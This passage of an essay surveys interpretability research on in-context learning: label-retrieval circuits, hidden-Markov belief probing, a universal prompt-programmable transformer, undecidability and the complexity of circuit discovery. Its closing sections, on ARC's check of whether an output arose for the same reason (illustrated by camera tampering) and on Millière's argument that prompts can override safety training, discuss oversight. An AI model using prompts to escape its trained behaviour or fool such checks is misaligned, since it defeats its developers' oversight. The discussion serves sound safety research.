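They fitted the constants on prompts with twelve examples, divided among two to six classes. The formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of the 140 Qwen heads that attended noticeably to the labels, and for 124 of 125 in Llama. With the same constants, the formula had a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama on prompts with one example per class, which they had left out of the fitting.

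On a harder test, using prompts with 18 examples, the formula's median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, above the threshold of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set in advance. The formula predicted too much attention for more than 90% of the heads. A head's total attention to the matching labels was nearly fixed, so extra examples mostly divided the same amount among more positions. One Qwen reader, for example, gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine. Gao and Gao can't yet explain this limit.

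The failure matters because an explanation of the learner should cover every context in its task family. This part of the explanation describes prompts with up to twelve examples well, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to longer prompts.

### Labels that already mean something

Arbitrary labels isolate what the model gets from the context, but most prompts use ordinary words. Gao and Gao tested labels such as "animal" and "food", both with their usual meanings and swapped, so that sentences about animals were labelled "food". In Qwen, the average margin for the label that fitted the examples was 5.40 nats with the usual meanings and 0.35 nats with the swapped ones. Half the sum of these margins, about 2.9 nats, is the part that follows the examples, and half the difference, about 2.5 nats, is the part that follows the meaning of the words.

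The second part lies outside the circuit, so when the labels have their usual meanings, even a perfect account of the circuit would explain only a little over half of the model's preference for the right answer. The first part involves more heads than it does with arbitrary labels, so the set had to grow to 189. In Qwen, those heads reproduced the first part closely under one replacement method (2.7 nats, compared with 2.9 in the intact model) but overshot it by almost 1 nat under the other.

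*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* reported that only large models follow examples whose labels contradict their meanings. Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a gate in Qwen models of every size they tested, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With exchanged labels, the margin rose from −0.03 nats in the smallest model to 1.05 in the largest, as the part that follows the examples grew faster than the part that follows meaning. On this evidence, what looks like a new ability can come from changes in the relative strength of mechanisms that small models already have.

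The circuit covers a small part of what people do with prompts. Gao and Gao limit their account to short sentences with single-token labels, mostly two classes and at most twelve examples. They didn't study instructions, long tasks or prompts that teach many classes. The base model's heads also did most of the same retrieval in a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, but the prompts were still lists of labelled sentences.

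### Decoding without control

Labelling sentences involves a fixed rule, but *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model must also track something that changes. The task is to predict the next symbol produced by a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose state is hidden and whose states each produce visible symbols with certain probabilities. Predicting well requires a belief, meaning a probability for each possible current state, and a rule for updating it. Language models are given only the symbols, yet their predictions often approach the best possible ones as the sequence gets longer.

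Dai and colleagues compared 12 pretrained models with known algorithms on 75 versions of the task, and no algorithm matched the models in every version. A linear probe could recover the ideal belief from Qwen3-1.7B's activations. To test whether the model used this belief, they patched activations at the last position between sequences that implied different hidden states, and checked whether the prediction changed to match.

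Patching worked in most layers, even when the patch changed only the few directions that the probe read. But in a version where the state changed slowly and the symbols were unreliable, patching failed in the first three layers, although the probe could already read the belief there. One likely reason is that the patch changed only the last position, so later layers could still gather information about the state from earlier positions. Dai and colleagues found that patching four to six earlier positions, mainly in later layers, was often enough to change the prediction even when they left the last position unchanged.

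In OLMo-2-1B, which did the task poorly, a probe recovered the belief well, but patching failed entirely, even when the researchers replaced the whole residual stream at the last position. Dai and colleagues count this as another case in which a model contains a quantity without using it, but their scoring suggests a second reading. A patch succeeds if the output matches the ideal prediction for the other sequence, whatever the model itself would have predicted. Replacing the whole residual stream after the last layer makes the model output its own prediction for that sequence, so a failure there can only mean that this prediction differed from the ideal one. The experiment shows that a decodable belief needn't lead to good predictions, but not that the activations have no effect.

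The logit lens translates an intermediate activation directly into output words, as if it came from the last layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model even where the logit lens can't decode the answer. In naming a word's first letter, steering scored 1.00 in a Gemma 2 model and the logit lens scored 0.08. Failure to decode a task state is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one.

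Dai and colleagues also tested predictions from simpler algorithms. In Qwen, the probe could recover a prediction based only on the latest symbol in both of the versions they compared most closely, but patching it had almost no effect when the state changed slowly. A predictor that weights the last four symbols, with weights fitted to the sequence so far, did better in both. They conclude that language models appear to learn approximations that resemble gradient descent over a short window. The evidence for the short window is stronger than the evidence for gradient descent. A predictor from the same family, fitted by ridge regression, also came close to the models' behaviour, and patching tests the resulting prediction rather than the fitting method.

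A belief about the hidden state changes with every symbol, so patching it helps to explain a run, meaning how the model applies a rule it has already learned. The predictor's weights are closer to the learned rule itself. Dai and colleagues decoded those weights from Qwen's activations but report no intervention on them. Their causal evidence therefore doesn't explain the learner, because it doesn't establish how the model gets a rule from the sequence or whether it stores the rule in the form that the probe recovered.

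## Is in-context learning harder to explain in principle?

Further experiments could fill many of the gaps in our understanding of the circuit for labelling sentences, but some arguments suggest that in-context learning would be hard to explain even with perfect tools. One starts from the idea that a prompt can act as a program.

An engineer who knows exactly how the chip in Jonas and Kording's study executes instructions still doesn't know what a particular program will do. If a language model executes its prompt in much the same way, then even with a complete explanation of the learner, we would still need to explain each function it learns.

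### One transformer for every program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a transformer can be an interpreter of this kind. They constructed one transformer, with fixed size and weights, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. (A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input in a finite number of steps.) The prompt depends only on the function, and the same prompt works for inputs of any length.

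The prompt contains a program in a very simple language. The program works on two endless tapes, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and a pointer marks the current cell on each tape. There are seven kinds of instruction: move a pointer left, move it right, write 0, write 1, jump to another instruction if the cell holds 0, jump if it holds 1, and halt. For example, this program reverses the bit in the current cell of one tape:

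```
0. If the cell holds 1, go to instruction 3.
1. Write 1.
2. Halt.
3. Write 0.
4. Halt.
```

The transformer has no tapes, so it records each step as text and reads that record to work out what the tapes would contain. If the cell holds 1, it records that the test succeeded, and then that it is jumping three instructions forward, writing 0 and halting. The pointer's position is the running total of its moves, with each move right counted as +1 and each move left as −1. Whenever the total is the same, the pointer is at the same cell. Attention computes averages instead of totals, so the construction uses normalisation to cancel the effect of the text's length.

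Qiu and colleagues also have to put the query on the tape. They express it as a record of imaginary steps that write the input, followed by a jump back to instruction 0. The transformer then continues as if it had carried out those steps.

The written record is essential. Without one, according to an earlier proof that Qiu and colleagues cite, a transformer can't tell whether a string of arbitrary length has an odd or even number of 1s. They also point out that their transformer can't have memorised every computable function, because there are infinitely many and it has finitely many parameters. The prompt can't list all the answers either, because it is finite and there are infinitely many possible inputs.

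The proof idealises transformers in several ways. Each attention head attends only to the tokens with the highest score, whereas real heads spread their attention more widely. The main theorem assumes exact arithmetic. A further result shows that the number of digits needed grows only slowly with the input's length and the program's running time, but real models use a fixed number of digits. The proof guarantees a gap of only about 1/I⁵ between competing attention scores, where I is the length of the whole text, which is about 10⁻¹⁵ for a thousand tokens. The record can also grow without limit, and generation may never end.

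Petrov and colleagues' theorem about approximating continuous functions has similar weaknesses, and neither theorem shows that training would produce such a transformer. Qiu and colleagues' prompts also state the program, so their transformer has no hidden rule to infer. By Zhao's condition, it follows instructions but doesn't learn from examples.

### What undecidability rules out

Some programs never halt, such as one with two instructions: write 0, then go back to the previous instruction if the cell holds 0. Given this program in its prompt, the constructed transformer would write the same steps forever.

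Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Rice's theorem extends this to questions about the function a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs 1, provided that the answer is yes for some computable functions and no for others. Both results apply to the constructed transformer because we can translate any program into a prompt for it, so no method can answer such a question correctly for every prompt.

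This limit rules out only a method that works for every prompt. We can still easily see what the bit-reversing program does and that the two-instruction program never halts, and we can follow any finite run from start to finish. We can also explain the learner, because we know what all seven kinds of instruction do and how the transformer carries them out.

Real models have a limited context window, which is the amount of text they can process at once. If the window holds L tokens and generation stops when it is full, every run ends within L steps, so we can find out what the model does with a given prompt and query by running it. Some systems drop the oldest tokens and continue, but the window can still hold only finitely many different texts. If the model always picks the most probable token, a text must eventually recur in the window, and from then on the output repeats.

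With a finite window, we could also settle any question about a learned function by trying every query, but in practice there are too many to try. The construction uses an alphabet of 23 tokens, which gives about 1.7 × 10²⁷ possible strings of 20 tokens. Testing them all at a billion per second would take more than 50 billion years. A real model's vocabulary is far larger, and a model that stores notes in files can work with more text than its window holds.

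A cleverer search might avoid most of this work, but probably not for every prompt. A standard NP-complete problem is to decide whether any query up to a certain length makes a program give a particular answer within a certain number of steps. We can check a proposed query quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

### The cost of finding a circuit

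Finding the parts of a network that produce a behaviour is also hard in the worst case. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for multilayer perceptrons, defining a circuit as a subset of the network's neurons. One question they analysed is whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network.

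The difficulty depends on how many inputs the circuit must cover. For one input, the problem is NP-complete, and we can check a proposed circuit by running it once. For all inputs, even checking a circuit may require a long search for an input on which it and the network disagree. This version belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder. The single-input problem can be translated efficiently into a well-studied logic problem that existing programs often solve well in practice, but the all-inputs problem probably can't.

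Adolfi and colleagues also considered questions about ablation and patching, such as whether changing a small set of neurons would change the output. These questions are also NP-complete for given inputs. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. If the usual assumptions of complexity theory are correct, no efficient method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

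Less ambitious questions can be much easier to answer. Suppose we want a circuit that reproduces the network's output for one input, but we need to identify only one neuron in it whose removal would change that output. We can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. For a network of 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 tests, whereas there are about 10³⁰ possible circuits. The resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues think some popular methods find circuits of this kind, which would explain why those circuits are often larger than necessary and fail on other inputs.

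These are worst-case results, so trained networks could have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the experimental evidence so far is against it. They recommend finding out what structure real networks have and designing methods that use it.

### Full access to a learning process

A different argument for pessimism concerns what we can foresee when we know the learning rule. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, note that researchers can have the complete learning algorithm, code, settings and data for a neural network and still not understand how its weights develop. They call this learning opacity. They attribute it to three features of training:

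- The result depends on how researchers choose the starting weights. In one experiment, changing a single parameter of the random distribution for those weights determined whether the network learned at all.
- Each weight's update depends on all the other weights, and each update changes the conditions for the next one.
- The result depends on the training data and their order. In another experiment, a change to one training image that people couldn't see reversed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

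Stein and Raidl say that a researcher has pragmatic understanding of a process if they can anticipate its main consequences without exact calculation and can control it. Researchers often lack this understanding of neural networks and have to train them to see what happens. Because the three features are fundamental to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. But they suggest that a coarser description that ignores individual weights might help.

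Their argument is about training weights, so it applies directly to the learner's causal history but only partly to learning from a prompt. The weights are already fixed, so there are no random starting weights to choose. Within one forward pass, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text, without the loop that connects one weight update to the next. A loop appears when the model reads text it has written, as in the construction of Qiu and colleagues. Sensitivity to data also carries over, since learning from a prompt requires the output to depend on the examples, and it can depend on their order too. Qwen, for instance, has heads that favour the most recent label and others that push against it.

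A process can also be hard to predict without being hard to explain. Stein and Raidl discuss the logistic map, a formula from population biology. In one version, the value after x is 4x(1 − x). If we start with 0.51, the value after ten steps is 0.530, but if we start with 0.52, it is 0.996. We know the rule, and it fully accounts for both results, but a small error in measuring the starting value ruins the forecast. A prompt doesn't have this problem because we know every token exactly. We can calculate what the model will do, even if there is no shortcut to the result.

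### Can we just read the prompt?

An optimist can reply to these arguments that in-context learning is not unusually hard to explain, because a learned function depends only on the fixed weights and the context, and anyone can read the context. The context is also far shorter than the data used to train a network. If we understood the learner, the context would contain everything else we needed to know about the function.

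This is true in a sense, but having the information doesn't guarantee that we can foresee its consequences. Consider a prompt that tells a model to take a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until the result is 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and reaches 9,232 on the way. The instructions are clear, but nothing in them suggests such a large difference, and mathematicians have tried for decades to prove that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

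Prompts made up of examples have a different problem because more than one rule can fit them. We can't tell from the four animal lines how the model will label a penguin, because that depends on which rule the learner uses. The reply therefore helps only if we already have a good explanation of the learner. We could then predict the label without examining the network again, and for short lists of examples this might take very little calculation.

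### Do trained models become interpreters?

Another reply is that training may never produce anything like the constructed transformer. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced offers some support, since it connects new labels to classes the model already represents and seems unable to construct unfamiliar ones. If real learners can produce only a limited range of functions, an explanation of the learner could state that range, and we wouldn't have to treat each prompt as an arbitrary program.

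However, we can't infer from Gao and Gao's results for short lists and small models what a larger model can do with detailed instructions and room to write out its reasoning. Qiu and colleagues proved that written steps greatly extend what a transformer can compute. The effects of a prompt can also be hard to predict even if the model can't run every program. For example, the instructions for halving and tripling need only basic arithmetic and repetition.

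A model that falls short of the construction can also be harder to explain. The constructed transformer follows every instruction exactly, so a person can predict what it will do by working through the program by hand. A trained model might skip a step, make an arithmetic mistake or interpret an instruction in an unexpected way. To predict its answer, we would have to know about these failures as well as the program.

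### Ordinary networks are hard too

Adolfi and colleagues proved the hardness results for ordinary multilayer perceptrons, which compute one fixed function and don't need to learn anything from their input, so the results aren't specific to in-context learning. Fixing part of such a network's input leaves an ordinary network that takes the rest of the input. For instance, if a neuron calculates 2c + 3x + 1, where c comes from the context and x from the query, and c is always 4, then the neuron calculates 3x + 9. Finding a circuit for the function learned from a fixed context is then the same kind of problem as finding one for a network trained to compute that function directly.

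In the worst case, explaining a function on every input is much harder than explaining a single run. Moving from a learned function to a learner doesn't add a similar difficulty, because a circuit for either has to work on every input in its domain. A learner's domain is much larger because it includes contexts as well as queries, but this doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class.

The reply refutes the claim that complexity theory makes learners a special case, but it doesn't show that prompted models are as easy to explain in practice. Researchers can spend years studying the one function computed by a network trained to recognise cats, whereas a language model computes a new function with every new context, often one that nobody has studied.

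If the model reuses one procedure, though, this variety could help researchers. They can look for components that do the same job in many contexts and use each new context to reject explanations that worked only by chance. Gao and Gao, for example, didn't need a separate account for each pair of labels. But the advantage shrinks if a model uses different mechanisms for different wordings, as Franco and colleagues found for the two-name task, and it would disappear if every prompt needed its own explanation. The amount of reuse depends on the model and the task, so it can't settle whether in-context learning is harder to explain in principle.

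### Different targets, different difficulties

The arguments on each side often concern different targets. Undecidability limits what we can know about learned functions in general, while the fact that one procedure serves many contexts is a reason for optimism about the learner. Comparing the constructed transformer with the models that Gao and Gao studied shows how the difficulty can move from one target to another:

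| Target | Constructed transformer | Small language model labelling sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Read the steps it wrote down | Trace which heads and layers affected the answer |
| Learned function | Can be as hard to foresee as any program | Usually easy to state: find the query's class and return its label |
| Learner | Seven kinds of instruction and a way to reconstruct the tapes | Only partly explained, even for short lists |

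The constructed transformer's learner is easy to explain, but some of the functions it learns are extremely difficult to explain. We can state the language model's function in a sentence, but researchers haven't fully explained how the model obtains it from the examples. A single answer for in-context learning as a whole would miss this difference. A model that follows complicated instructions could be difficult to explain in both ways, since its weights weren't designed to be understood and its prompts can specify long computations.

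### Did the output arise for the same reason?

We may not need to explain every learned function in advance. ARC has proposed the more limited goal of explaining a model's usual behaviour and then checking whether a new output arose for the same reason. In one of its examples, a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. The model could be predicting that a person will stand in front of the camera, or that someone will tamper with the camera to show a picture of a face. The predicted image is the same in both cases, so we could tell them apart only by knowing what led to the prediction.

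The same question applies to in-context learning. After the animal prompt, a model might label a new fish "vump" because it retrieved the label of the other fish, or because "vump" was the most recent label. If we had explained the first mechanism, we could test whether it produced the new answer and treat the answer with caution if it didn't. This would be useful even if we couldn't explain the other mechanism.

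Such a test may not always be possible. ARC distinguishes two conjectures, both of which it regards as open. The first is that we can efficiently find explanations specific enough to separate such cases. The second is that we can efficiently find a test of any kind that separates them. If the second is false, the problem isn't limited to interpretability, because even correct labels for every past case wouldn't let us train a system to recognise the difference in new ones.

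One case ARC considers comes from number theory. If n is prime, then xⁿ − x is divisible by n for every whole number x. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes this test for every x. It passes for a different reason than primes do, and the test can't distinguish the two reasons. Mathematicians have a slightly different test that quickly identifies such numbers. ARC wants to know whether we can always improve a test in this way or primes are a lucky case.

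For a learner, whether two outputs arise for the same reason also depends on how specific the explanation is. If the explanation is that the model follows the instructions in its prompt, a harmless answer and a harmful one could both arise for the same reason, just as a working processor can run two different programs. To distinguish them, the explanation would have to include more about what the model computes from the particular context, which brings back some of the work that the same-reason question was supposed to avoid.

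Timing is also a problem, because a new prompt creates a new function without further training. ARC hopes to search for explanations during training, which might produce an explanation of the learner. We would still have to derive the new function's explanation from the explanation of the learner and the context, or search again with each prompt. A new search might be feasible if, as ARC conjectures, finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model.

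### Openness to instruction

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that the openness that makes language models useful also makes them unreliable. Users can give a model a task that its developers never prepared it for by describing the task in a prompt, but a prompt can also lead the model away from the behaviour its developers trained into it. On this view, developers can't remove this weakness, even in future models, without severely reducing what the models can do. A longer context window gives more room both to the developers' instructions and to text that undermines them.

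Millière partly relies on the theory that learning from a prompt resembles gradient descent. If a prompt acts like a temporary round of training, it could undo the effects of earlier safety training. He acknowledges that most of the research behind this theory used toy models and simplifying assumptions. His main argument doesn't depend on the theory, because a model that retrieves labels or follows instructions also changes its behaviour in response to the prompt, whether or not anything inside it resembles training.

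His argument is more about controlling a model than explaining it, and we can sometimes explain a model without being able to control it. We understand the constructed transformer completely, but we can't control what it does if someone else writes the prompt. We also can't predict a model's output from its weights alone when the output depends on a prompt that nobody has written yet. The same is true of a calculator, whose designers don't know which sums people will enter. They can still guarantee something about every sum, and a comparable guarantee for a language model would be valuable even if individual prompts remained hard to foresee.

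Guarantees of this kind usually require giving something up. If we removed backward jumps from the language of Qiu and colleagues, every program would halt, since each instruction would run at most once. But a program with 50 instructions could then examine at most 50 cells, so it couldn't tell whether a longer input had an odd number of 1s. Millière describes this kind of trade-off, though it can be much milder. Some programming languages allow repetition but require the program to fix the number of repetitions before each loop begins. Every program in such a language halts, and the language can still express almost any calculation people need in practice. It would be much harder to find a similar restriction for a language model that rules out harmful behaviour and keeps most of the usefulness, because harmful behaviour, unlike halting, isn't easy to define.
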